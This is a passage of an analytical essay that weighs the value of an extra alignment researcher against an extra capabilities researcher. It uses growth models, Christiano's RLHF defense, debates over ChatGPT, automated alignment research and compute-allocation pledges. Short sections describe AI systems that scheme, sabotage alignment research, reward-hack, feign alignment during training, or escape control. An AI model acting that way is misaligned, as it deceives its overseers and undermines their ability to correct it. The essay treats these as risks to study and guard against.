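Capabilities researchers are harder to count. The 11,000 employees include lawyers and salespeople but exclude everyone at universities, chip makers and other AI companies. If a quarter of the roughly 10,600 employees outside safety do capabilities research, and we ignore everyone elsewhere, there are about 2,700 capabilities researchers to 900 in safety, or 3 to 1. If all of them do, as many again work elsewhere, and McAleese's figure of 620 safety researchers is right, the ratio is 34 to 1. Ten to one is a reasonable round number within that range, but no one has established it by counting.

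Headcounts can also exaggerate the gap between the fields, because the unknown-difficulty model uses the total effort so far. In a field of N people that has always grown at a continuous rate *g*, that total is N/*g* person-years. McAleese fits a growth rate of 21% a year to technical safety staff, which makes *g* about 0.19 and the total about 3,250 person-years. If the capabilities field had ten times the staff but had grown by 40% a year, its total would be 5.7 times as large, because a larger share of its people would have joined recently.

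Each new researcher also adds less as the field grows. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 researchers worked full time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and six times as many did by 2025. Under the 1/N rule, someone who joined in 2025 added a sixth of what a similar person would have added in 2018.

### Fields that are too small

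The rule gives absurd results for very small fields. It implies that the first researcher on any problem is enormously valuable, although many problems need a minimum amount of effort before there is any progress. Neither one nor two million dollars would have been enough to develop a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people. Global Priorities Project describes a similar exception, a task that includes 1,000 units of predictable work plus a part of unknown difficulty. The chance of success is zero up to 1,000 units and may then rise quickly. Below such a threshold, the field has increasing returns, and a lone newcomer achieves little unless others follow.

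Technical safety research as a whole has hundreds of people and thousands of person-years of work behind it, so it is probably past this point, but parts of it may not be. McAleese counts only eight people at active organizations devoted to agent foundations. If the value of another researcher is taken literally as 1/N, one more person there is worth 78 times as much as one more person in technical safety in general. But anyone can produce such a number by defining a field narrowly enough. Someone who invents a new approach, for example, could be counted as the only person in a field.

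The rule is more reliable for comparing whole bodies of work with similar goals. Within alignment, if few people work on an approach, that is a reason to look at it, but it may also mean that capable people looked at it and chose to work on something else.

### Mentors and research leads

Attracting more applicants doesn't necessarily add more researchers. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a training program for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that many talented junior researchers were arriving, but organizations had too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number before quality suffers, so organizations hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money to hire more people. The interviews were not a quantitative survey, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*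 reached the same conclusion about technical research from about three years of posts on hiring.

Fast growth makes this almost unavoidable. A field that grows by 21% a year doubles in 3.6 years, so even if nobody leaves, half its members joined within that time. Some newcomers bring senior experience from other fields, but most people who know this one well enough to lead research in it have to come from the half who have been there longer.

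In a hypothetical field of 600, 120 mentors each have four junior researchers and cannot take a fifth. A new mentor makes room for four more juniors, so the field gains five people. A new junior gets a place only by displacing another applicant. If the newcomer is 10% more productive than the person displaced, the field gains a tenth of a researcher. That is the same percentage gain as a field of 6,000 would get from a full extra researcher, so the smaller field loses its tenfold advantage.

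This is a serious objection to telling every interested graduate to apply for a safety job. It's a weaker reason to prefer capabilities research, since someone hired by a laboratory with many good candidates also displaces another applicant. The objection applies least to people who can choose their own research questions, supervise others, or make existing mentors more productive. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, which MATS published in 2024, found that organizations of 10 to 30 people prioritized strong managers and communicators, whom it calls amplifiers. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding more amplifiers was the low-hanging fruit in building the field.

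The limit can loosen as junior researchers become senior, but that takes years. AI tools may not help much at first. MATS Research's interviewees said that senior engineers used these tools far better than junior ones, who often accepted bad code. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

### If alignment is very hard

How much we can expect one more person to help alignment depends on how confident we are that the problem needs far more work than will be done in time. If a solution is needed in a decade, and technical safety research keeps growing by 21% a year until then, the total effort will rise from 3,250 person-years to about 22,000. Suppose that the problem could need any total up to a million person-years, with every doubling equally likely to be the one that solves it. An extra person-year then raises the chance of success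 in time by about 1 in 126,000. If the upper limit is a hundred million instead, the increase is 1 in 227,000, so making the limit a hundred times higher reduces the extra person's effect by less than half.

The objection succeeds if someone is sure that alignment needs at least, say, 100,000 person-years. The field will then fall short with or without the newcomer, and only a much larger effort or a much later deadline would help. The objection also succeeds if alignment is hard because it requires waiting, as in Soares's toy model, since the logarithm depends on total person-years, whether or not they can happen at the same time. Alignment may also have no solution, and a person who gives it a 50% chance of being solvable should halve the estimated benefit.

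Slow progress so far is only weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. When an approach fails, the problem may be hard or the approach may be bad, and a small field that has tried only a few approaches has trouble telling which.

### Whether progress in the two fields is worth the same

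The 1/N rule compares amounts of progress, but a unit of progress may be more valuable in one field than in the other. If returns are logarithmic and a unit of progress has value *V*, one more person is worth *Vk/N* in each field. If capabilities research has ten times as many people as alignment, someone who thinks both kinds of progress are good should still choose capabilities if its *Vk* is more than ten times as large.

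The comparison also depends on the units. If yearly progress grows as N^0.7, one more person adds only twice as much to a field of 1,000 as to a field of 10,000. As a percentage of each field's current output, the gain is 0.07% in the smaller field and 0.007% in the larger, which is a factor of ten again. Percentages are the right unit if each field has a fixed amount of work to finish and we want to know when it will finish. Working 0.07% faster on a 20-year problem saves about five days, provided the work is parallelizable.

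V also depends on timing. Cotton-Barratt points out that if nobody does some research now, somebody will probably do it later, so most of the benefit of doing it now is having the result sooner. A medical advance that AI makes possible is still valuable if it comes a year late, but a method for aligning AI systems may be of little use if it comes after the systems that needed it.

Many supporters of the neglectedness argument think that faster capabilities research is harmful, which makes its V negative. They can therefore choose between the fields without using 1/N. The size of the capabilities field still matters to them, because the more people it already has, the less harm one more can do.

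## The view that extra capabilities work costs little time

The harm one more capabilities researcher does depends on how much sooner AGI arrives because of that person. Some people think the difference is usually minutes or days, because the field is already large, somebody else would soon have found the same results, and easy gains made now can't be made again later. Paul Christiano used this reasoning to defend his early work at OpenAI on a training method later used in ChatGPT.

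### Adding a year of effort

Suppose that AGI arrives once the field has put in a certain total amount of effort, and that yearly effort grows by 50% a year. If AGI is eight years away, the field will by then be doing 1.5^8, or 25.6, times as much work per year as it does today. An extra year's worth of today's effort saves only 1/25.6 of a year at the end, or about two weeks. With a growth rate of *g* and *T* years to go, the time saved is roughly

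$$\frac{E}{(1+g)^{T}}$$

where E is the extra effort, measured in years of work at today's rate.

In a field of 10,000 people, one extra person-year is a ten-thousandth of today's yearly effort, so it brings AGI forward by about two minutes. Someone who joins now and stays for all eight years brings it forward by 16 minutes. If the serial part of alignment could take anywhere from 5 to 45 years, even losing the full two weeks would lower the chance of finishing it in time by only about 0.1 percentage points.

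Rising difficulty doesn't change this result, since only total effort so far matters, but duplication increases the time lost. With a lambda of 0.7, an extra person today adds only 70% as much as the average person, but the field's later growth also adds less. After eight years, the field does 9.7 times as much useful work per year instead of 25.6 times, so the extra person-year loses nearly four minutes instead of two.

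An extra person-year of capabilities work also brings AGI forward by more when AGI is closer. If AGI is two years away, effort has time to grow by a factor of only 2.25, and with no duplication the extra person-year brings AGI forward by 23 minutes. These effects add up to 11 days if a thousand people each work for the full eight years, so the figure for one person means little until we compare it with what that person could have done for alignment.

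### Discoveries that somebody else would have made

Research groups often look for the same idea at the same time. Suppose 20 groups are looking for one, and each would need ten years on average to find it alone. If their chances are independent and constant over time, one of them will find it after six months on average. A twenty-first group would have a 1 in 21 chance of finding it first. If it did, it might get all the credit, but the others would have found the idea an average of six months later. Adding the group therefore brings the discovery forward by about nine days on average.

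The cumulative effort example fails when work done today changes how much the field can do later. An early success may attract investors, or a new tool may make everyone more productive. The table shows how much difference this makes when AGI is eight years away and effort would otherwise grow by 50% a year.

| Change today | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| The field does 1% more work for one year | 3.4 hours |
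| An idea makes everyone 1% more productive from now on | 9 days |
| The same idea, if somebody else would have found it two years later | 11 hours |
| Yearly effort grows by 51% a year instead of 50% | 33 days |

An idea that lasts is worth about 60 times as much as a single year of extra work, but most of that advantage disappears if someone else would have found the idea two years later. The last row is the most worrying for someone who wants more time, because a product that makes investors slightly more enthusiastic every year could matter more than any technical result behind it.

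### Christiano's defense of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people like. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the first model toward answers the second scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that the work had done more good than harm.

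He had wanted to get to harder problems, such as how to train AI systems on tasks whose results people can't easily judge. Proposed solutions, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human, use the same ingredients as RLHF. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in what would go wrong once it worked.

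He thought the extra capabilities work took away little time. Imitating good human answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and developers had other rough fixes for obvious problems. The more commercially valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. Safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so he expected the side effects of their work to account for a small share of the field's progress.

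His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The percentage and the number of days agree if nothing later cancels the gain, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. But if AGI came ten years after he left, and effort grew by 50% a year throughout, the same contribution would bring it forward by less than an hour.

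A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and differently matters, and is the main effect of most science and engineering. He is right, but this also means that if others would have developed RLHF later, his work did less good as well as less harm. If RLHF came a year early, both alignment and capabilities researchers got it a year early, and his defense holds only if alignment researchers made better use of that year.

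Christiano admitted that they may not have. Most of the follow-up work didn't work well on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and seemed to start working only on later models. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Alignment researchers could perhaps have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models. Christiano called this the most compelling argument that the work had little impact.

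### Time lost now and time lost later

Christiano also thinks that the effect of an early delay shrinks over time. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, the field would later make up half to two thirds of that year, because it would make the remaining easy gains faster.

This guess depends on what keeps growing during the delay. Suppose all capabilities work stops for a year. If money, chips and staff also stop growing, AGI arrives a full year later. If they keep growing, so that the field restarts 50% larger, AGI that was eight years away arrives only two and a half weeks later than it would have. Christiano's guess implies a delay between these two, of four to six months. He told Patel that a pause would do net harm if companies kept making chips and building data centers throughout,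 though he doubted that chip makers could keep expanding without the demand.

He also values a week late in AI development more than a week early on. Few people were doing anything to reduce AI risk in 2018, so he thought it did little harm if an event like ChatGPT's release alerted people to AI's capabilities a week sooner. If people notice how capable AI has become only later, they have less time to prepare before facing dangerous systems. Still, he told Patel that slower AI development would be good on balance, and that ChatGPT's publicity had probably done net harm by speeding up development, though much less than a general acceleration would have.

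### The dispute over ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano's estimate in the comments on the RLHF post. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He compared ChatGPT's impact to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, and attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF. When he learned that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

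Christiano thought ChatGPT's release mattered because the product was easy to use and few people had noticed how good language models already were. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, but OpenAI used RLHF on it too, so we can't tell from its success what would have happened without RLHF.

They also disagreed about how much one event could change total investment. Habryka guessed that the world invested $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, which another commenter thought far too high. Habryka estimated that successful products could account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation between years, and he didn't think it strange for the most successful one to account for $10 billion. Christiano first objected that if every important event had an effect this large, the total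 would far exceed the actual variation. He then corrected himself, because the variances of independent effects add, so a hundred independent events that each move investment by $10 billion produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion. Another commenter added that if a company needs both of its founders, each founder's impact equals that of the whole company.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he was willing to accept a 2% to 5% increase in investment. He thought this might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought much of the new money would go directly into building AGI, which would make it three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. He also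 saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

In the cumulative-effort example, a 5% increase that lasts one year saves 17 hours, while a permanent 5% increase saves six weeks. So the two men could disagree greatly about the time even if they agreed about the money. Habryka's figure of 8 to 16 weeks is well short of a year. With the same 5-to-45-year range, losing that much time would lower the chance of finishing the serial part in time by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. That is a lot of harm from one product, but not enough to make every alignment project with commercial uses a mistake.

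The evidence about RLHF was weak. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened users. Habryka believed Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, so he took this as a sign that companies could not make a commercially usable chatbot without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, pointing out that it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

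### Whether alignment work speeds up AI

People are more willing to buy and deploy AI systems that do what they want. Christiano therefore told Patel that alignment can be grouped with capabilities, and that better alignment adds to AI's other dangers, including its usefulness to authoritarian governments. He still thought it would be crazy to make alignment the first of these technologies to hold back, because someone who wants to slow AI would give up less by limiting computing power or the most capable models. He also expected alignment work to significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it had sped up AI by a year.

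Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. Nobody would deploy it until developers could get it to clean the way its owner wants. Garfinkel sees this as good news, since companies can't profit from the robot until they have solved part of the alignment problem. *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* quotes his example but raises the concern that the same link could be harmful, because partial safety work can let companies deploy systems that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory.

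Christiano also claimed that if faster AI were bad only because it left less time for alignment, alignment work could never do net harm by speeding AI up. This would be true if alignment progress were a single quantity, but it is false in Soares's toy model, where work on the divisible part of alignment uses up calendar time that the serial part needs.

### The need for capable models to study

Many alignment researchers want to study problems that weak models don't have. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when people have systems much closer to being dangerous. Such systems could show interesting forms of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, and of deceptive alignment, where it behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. On this view, some capabilities work helps alignment by supplying models that have these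 problems.

The cumulative-effort example gives this argument some support. Suppose a model worth studying is four years away and AGI is eight years away. An extra year of today's effort brings the model forward by 72 days but AGI by only 14, so alignment researchers get 58 more days with the model before AGI arrives.

But one person's share of this is tiny. In a capabilities field of 10,000, an extra person-year lengthens the interval by about eight minutes. If 2,000 people work on safety by then, those eight minutes add up to about 12 days of one person's labor. The capabilities researcher could instead have spent the year on alignment. For the capabilities job to be the better choice, alignment work on the later model would have to be about 30 times as valuable as alignment work today. The less time one capabilities researcher takes away from alignment by speeding up the models, the less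 that person can claim to help alignment by doing so.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) also reject the argument for advancing capabilities in order to study them. They say researchers can already make progress on plenty of neglected safety problems, whereas general capabilities are obviously not neglected. Safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field and study the resulting models.

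### Keeping side effects small

Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced the term "capabilities externality" and recommend that safety researchers avoid such side effects where they can. Smarter models may avoid some accidents but can also do more damage, so a method that improves a safety score only by making the model smarter hasn't clearly made anyone safer.

They want researchers to measure how far a method advances its safety goal and how far it improves standard measures of ability, such as accuracy at recognizing images. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when a system meets something unusual. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it with little or no gain in accuracy. Truthfulness is harder to separate from capabilities because a model can become more truthful by knowing more. They therefore suggest working on honesty and on whether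 the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

They worry about training on user preferences because users prefer smarter models. That criticism applies directly to RLHF, and they made it months before ChatGPT came out. But their test measures a method's effect on a model and leaves out the model's effect on investment, and most of the harm that Habryka attributed to RLHF came through investors and rival companies.

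Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard is stricter than Christiano's, who accepts side effects if the benefits are larger. Part of the case for strictness is that people judge their own work badly. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention research teams who say they must build strong AI before anyone else does because their motives are the purest. They find it highly dubious that a team could count on keeping a large lead, and even if it could, more safety research might reduce risk further. Habryka objected that in earlier conversations people had defended RLHF research on the grounds that it might not happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that somebody else would have done it anyway. He also recalled Christiano saying that RLHF was unlikely to matter as much commercially as it later did, though he said he might be misremembering. Christiano replied that he had always expected others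 to develop RLHF eventually.

An estimate of a few days is convenient for someone who did the work. But Christiano published his reasons along with the guess, and the true figure would have to be about a hundred times higher to reach a year. A sensible precaution would be to ask someone with no stake in a project to estimate how long others would take to get the same result.

### Investment after 2023

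Investment has grown a lot since then. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77%, from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026. Not all of this is for AI, but the total is well above the top of Habryka's range for the whole world's AI investment in 2023. He was right to expect Google and Microsoft to commit heavily to AI.

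The spending figures can't establish how much of this growth ChatGPT caused, because they don't show how much these companies would have invested if OpenAI had released a worse chatbot or waited another year. If investment would have taken off anyway, the boom strengthens Christiano's argument, because faster growth makes any early contribution a smaller share of the total. With effort growing by 77% a year, an extra year of work eight years before AGI saves less than four days instead of two weeks. If ChatGPT's success caused much of the growth, Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks may be too low.

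## The view that AI systems will do most alignment research

If automated researchers soon supply far more labor than people do, the number of people working on alignment today may have little effect on how much alignment research eventually gets done. If a developer ran the equivalent of 100,000 automated researchers, moving 1% of them from capabilities to alignment would add 1,000, more than the 620 people McAleese counted in technical safety. On this view, the most important decision is how developers divide AI labor and computing power, and people who work on alignment now should mainly prepare to hand the work over.

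OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to pursue this plan by building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person. The company still hopes that automated research will help solve alignment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday, up from less than one before June. A day of agent time is not yet worth a day of a researcher's time. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

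### More copies and faster thinking

A developer can add AI labor by running more copies of an automated researcher or by making each copy think faster. With a lambda of 0.7, running ten times as many copies produces only about five times the progress per year, because the copies duplicate some of each other's work. If every researcher instead thinks ten times as fast, and nothing else slows them down, progress is ten times as fast, because they can read each result before choosing the next step.

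The difference is greater for sequential work. In Soares's toy model, more copies don't help at all with the 25-year pieces. Faster thinking does help, but it can't shorten an experiment that takes a fixed amount of time.

| What the 25 years consist of | Ten times as many researchers | Researchers who think ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years of thinking | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| 15 years of thinking, 10 of waiting for experiments | 25 years | 11.5 years |
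| 5 years of thinking, 20 of waiting for experiments | 25 years | 20.5 years |

Faster thinking also speeds up capabilities research. As in Grace's argument about better tools, an equal speedup in both fields would not change which one reaches its goal first. But capabilities research depends more on long training runs, so theoretical alignment work might speed up more. If Soares is right that the longest steps in alignment are theoretical, that speedup would help most where alignment is slowest. However, theory may also be the last kind of research that AI systems learn to do well.

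### Whether early human work keeps its value

People sometimes say that most of the important safety research will happen at "crunch time", shortly before very capable AI arrives, and that work done now is marginal. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* calls the assumption behind this an additive model, in which solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, people do some of it, and AI systems do the rest.

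His alternative is a multiplicative model, in which people manage AI systems that do the research. Progress then depends on how well people can direct the systems and judge the results, so they get more out of the AI labor if they already understand more.

Suppose people have put 3,000 person-years into alignment before the handover, and AI systems then do the equivalent of 30,000. If the two add up, an extra 300 person-years of early human work raises the total by 0.9%, from 33,000 to 33,300. Now suppose that each person-year of early work lets people make good use of ten years of AI labor. The extra 300 person-years then add 3,000 years of useful AI work, and the total rises by 10%, to 36,300.

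If AI labor were ten times as plentiful, the same early work would add only 0.1% in the additive case but still 10% in the multiplicative one. In an intermediate case, where useful AI labor grew with the square root of early human work, the gain in the original example would be about 5%.

One commenter gave some evidence for the multiplicative model from his own experience. He found language models useful only when he asked about something he almost knew already, because then he could tell a correct answer from the convincing wrong ones that usually came first. Another commenter asked whether this means current research is more useful for training researchers than for its results. Gietelink Oldenziel thought it was useful for both.

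A third commenter doubted that human expertise would limit progress for long. Someone who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem could study that problem now or work on scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. The commenter preferred scalable oversight because it would let people safely use more powerful models, which would help with everyone's problems. Someone replied that nobody can measure whether a more powerful model is being used at the same level of risk, and that learning to measure this would take the kind of basic research the commenter wanted to postpone.

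The third commenter still wanted people to do other research. He also recommended working on problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as conceptual questions and policy, and on problems that a few years of human work could make easier to automate. Early work to make problems easier to automate has a multiplying effect even if nobody needs expert managers later.

Capabilities researchers' knowledge may also make AI labor more productive. By one estimate, an extra person-year of capabilities work brings AGI forward by about two minutes, but this assumes that early effort only adds to later effort. If the person-year instead makes all later AI labor more productive, it brings AGI forward by more than that and does more harm.

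### Which kind of research AI speeds up first

Automation could greatly help alignment research but still come too late if it speeds up capabilities research first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026) contrasts two futures. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but doesn't do the same for alignment research until 2032. In the other, AI speeds up alignment research first, and researchers solve the main alignment problems before capabilities take off.

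To estimate which is more likely, the author scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI should speed up the area sooner. The two factors with the highest weights, 2.5 each, were how easily researchers can tell whether they are making progress and how much labor, rather than computing power, limits them. Reliance on engineering rather than insight had a weight of 1.5, and short tasks 1. Commercial incentives (0.5), the risk that AI systems sabotage the research (0.4) and the amount of available data (0.2) had the lowest weights. The scores combine the author's judgments with ratings from three AI systems, in a ratio of five to three.

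| Area | Ease of telling progress | Short of labor rather than computing power | Weighted average of all seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | **5.21** |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control (using AI safely even if it is hostile) | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Scalable oversight | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |
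| **Capabilities** | | | **6.45** |
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools) | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and use | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting data | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Later stages of training | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Better algorithms for initial training | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |

The author concludes that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. Research on better algorithms for initial training is the exception, because progress there depends so much on computing power.

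These scores have no units of time, so the gap between 5.21 and 6.45 could mean a month or several years. The author spent about a week on the model and warns that its result is sensitive to the weights. The model leaves out how parallelizable each area is and where the work would still have to wait for people. New AI systems might also speed up every area at almost the same time.

Either of two changes to the averages would nearly close the gap between safety and capabilities. If safety researchers could judge their progress as easily as capabilities researchers can, safety would score 6.39. Doubling the weight on computing power would make the scores 5.9 against 6.0. The second change may be reasonable, since OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

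One commenter expected capabilities research to become harder to evaluate. Once AI systems can do most week-long tasks, testing whether a new system is better could take weeks, while many alignment experiments would still take minutes or hours. He granted that this doesn't apply to making existing models cheaper, or to initial training, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. If the other three capabilities areas became as hard to evaluate as the average safety area, capabilities would still score 5.83, which would narrow the gap with safety but not reverse it.

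The author mainly proposes that safety researchers build tools now to automate their own work. They could also turn more safety problems into tasks with measurable results and write detailed research proposals for AI systems to carry out. Some of these tools would also help capabilities research, though the author expects them to help safety more.

Developers could help by using each new model only for safety research for a month before they use it to improve capabilities. The benefit depends on how much the model speeds up research. If it makes research 10% faster, that month gives safety researchers about three extra days of progress at their old pace. If it makes research ten times as fast, they gain nine extra months.

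### Checking what automated researchers produce

Producing more research helps only if somebody can tell which results are right. Suppose a researcher spends nine days producing a result and one day checking it. If AI can produce the result almost instantly, the researcher can get through ten times as many results. If producing and checking had instead taken five days each, the researcher could get through only twice as many.

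Human review has already become the bottleneck in Anthropic's software development as its AI model Claude has written more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Arguments about whether a future AI system will stay safe are harder to test than code, so checking them should take a larger share of human time. Experiments with automated alignment researchers give some direct evidence on this.

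The AI systems doing alignment research may also be scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing other goals. Scheming systems would have more reason to sabotage alignment research than efficiency research. A commenter on the 2026 model replied that AI systems as capable as people may well not be scheming, in which case alignment might keep up with capabilities. The model had already halved the weight on this risk because of that uncertainty. If the risk is left out entirely, capabilities research still comes out ahead, at 6.3 against 5.4.

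AI labor can take over some of the checking, but people then have to trust the AI systems that do it. This is a good reason to work on control and scalable oversight before the handover. It's a weaker reason to think automation won't help at all, because people can check the results of dangerous capability tests and much of control research by experiment.

### If the period of abundant AI labor is short

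AI systems may do a huge amount of alignment work, but only for a short time before they become too capable to control. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* cites an estimate by the research group Forethought that fully automating AI research has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

Faster thinking lets researchers get more done in a short period. If they think ten times as fast for a year, they can do ten years of thinking but only one year of experiments. If the remaining steps take six years of thinking at normal speed and three months of experiments, all in sequence, they would take about ten months. With six months of experiments, they would take about thirteen, which is longer than the year available. People can reduce the risk of running out of time by starting the slowest experiments now, because extra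 AI labor later won't make up for the wait.

Another response is to make the period longer. If AI systems do ten times as much alignment research per year as people do today, and all research simply adds up, a year's delay at that point allows as much work as ten years at today's pace. This also supports Christiano's preference for delays late in AI development.

The developers themselves don't assume that alignment will keep up. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI systems that fully automate their own improvement. Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or pause development so that alignment research can catch up, as The Decoder reported. Letting AI systems do most of the work therefore doesn't remove the need for calendar time, though it may postpone that need.

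### How developers divide AI labor and computing power

Developers may direct most AI labor to capabilities, as they do with human labor, because they have strong commercial reasons to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing for its stock market listing to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to rivals if that plan fails.

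Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% for research and development driven by AI systems. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) explains that safety here includes interpretability and evaluations as well as alignment. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power.

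The 12% figure is encouraging in one respect, because safety had a larger share of AI-driven work than of other work. But AI-driven work outside safety still used about seven times as much computing power as AI-driven safety work, which is not far from the rough ratio of ten to one for people. The figures also come from a single week at a single company.

Giving safety research a larger share of computing power might slow developers' other work less than they fear. If, for illustration, computing power has a lambda of 0.7 in both fields, raising the safety share from 12% to 24% would make safety research about 62% faster and everything else about 10% slower.

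### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team over four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team, which had about 25 people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, according to six people familiar with it, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

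According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed the pledge in August 2024, but The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes the pledge as covering safety measures, a much broader category than the team's research.

The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI would have until July 2027 to keep it. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company acquired more. If the total grew tenfold, the pledged 20% would become 2%.

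A more recent figure of 20%, from Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, is the extra compute used to monitor AI systems. Monitoring may prevent accidents, but it isn't alignment research.

### Making commitments easier to check

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for capabilities research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes then limiting the share used for capabilities research. In the paper's example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap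 from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

Any such rule has to define capabilities research, and companies could relabel their work to get around it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything a company does, partly because it would leave no computing power for safety research.

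A limit that covers only some capabilities work may also do little for alignment. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because the model might have dangerous cyber capabilities. The next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

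## How quickly returns fall in capabilities research

The less another capabilities researcher adds to the field's progress, the less calendar time alignment researchers lose. Economists have tried to measure how quickly returns to research fall, usually by comparing a field's growth with the effort it took. When they study AI, they mostly want to know whether progress would keep accelerating once AI systems did the research, which depends on a different number from the one needed to estimate what one more person adds.

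### Chips and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each produces, which it calls research productivity. It finds that research effort rose substantially across a range of industries, products and firms, while research productivity fell sharply.

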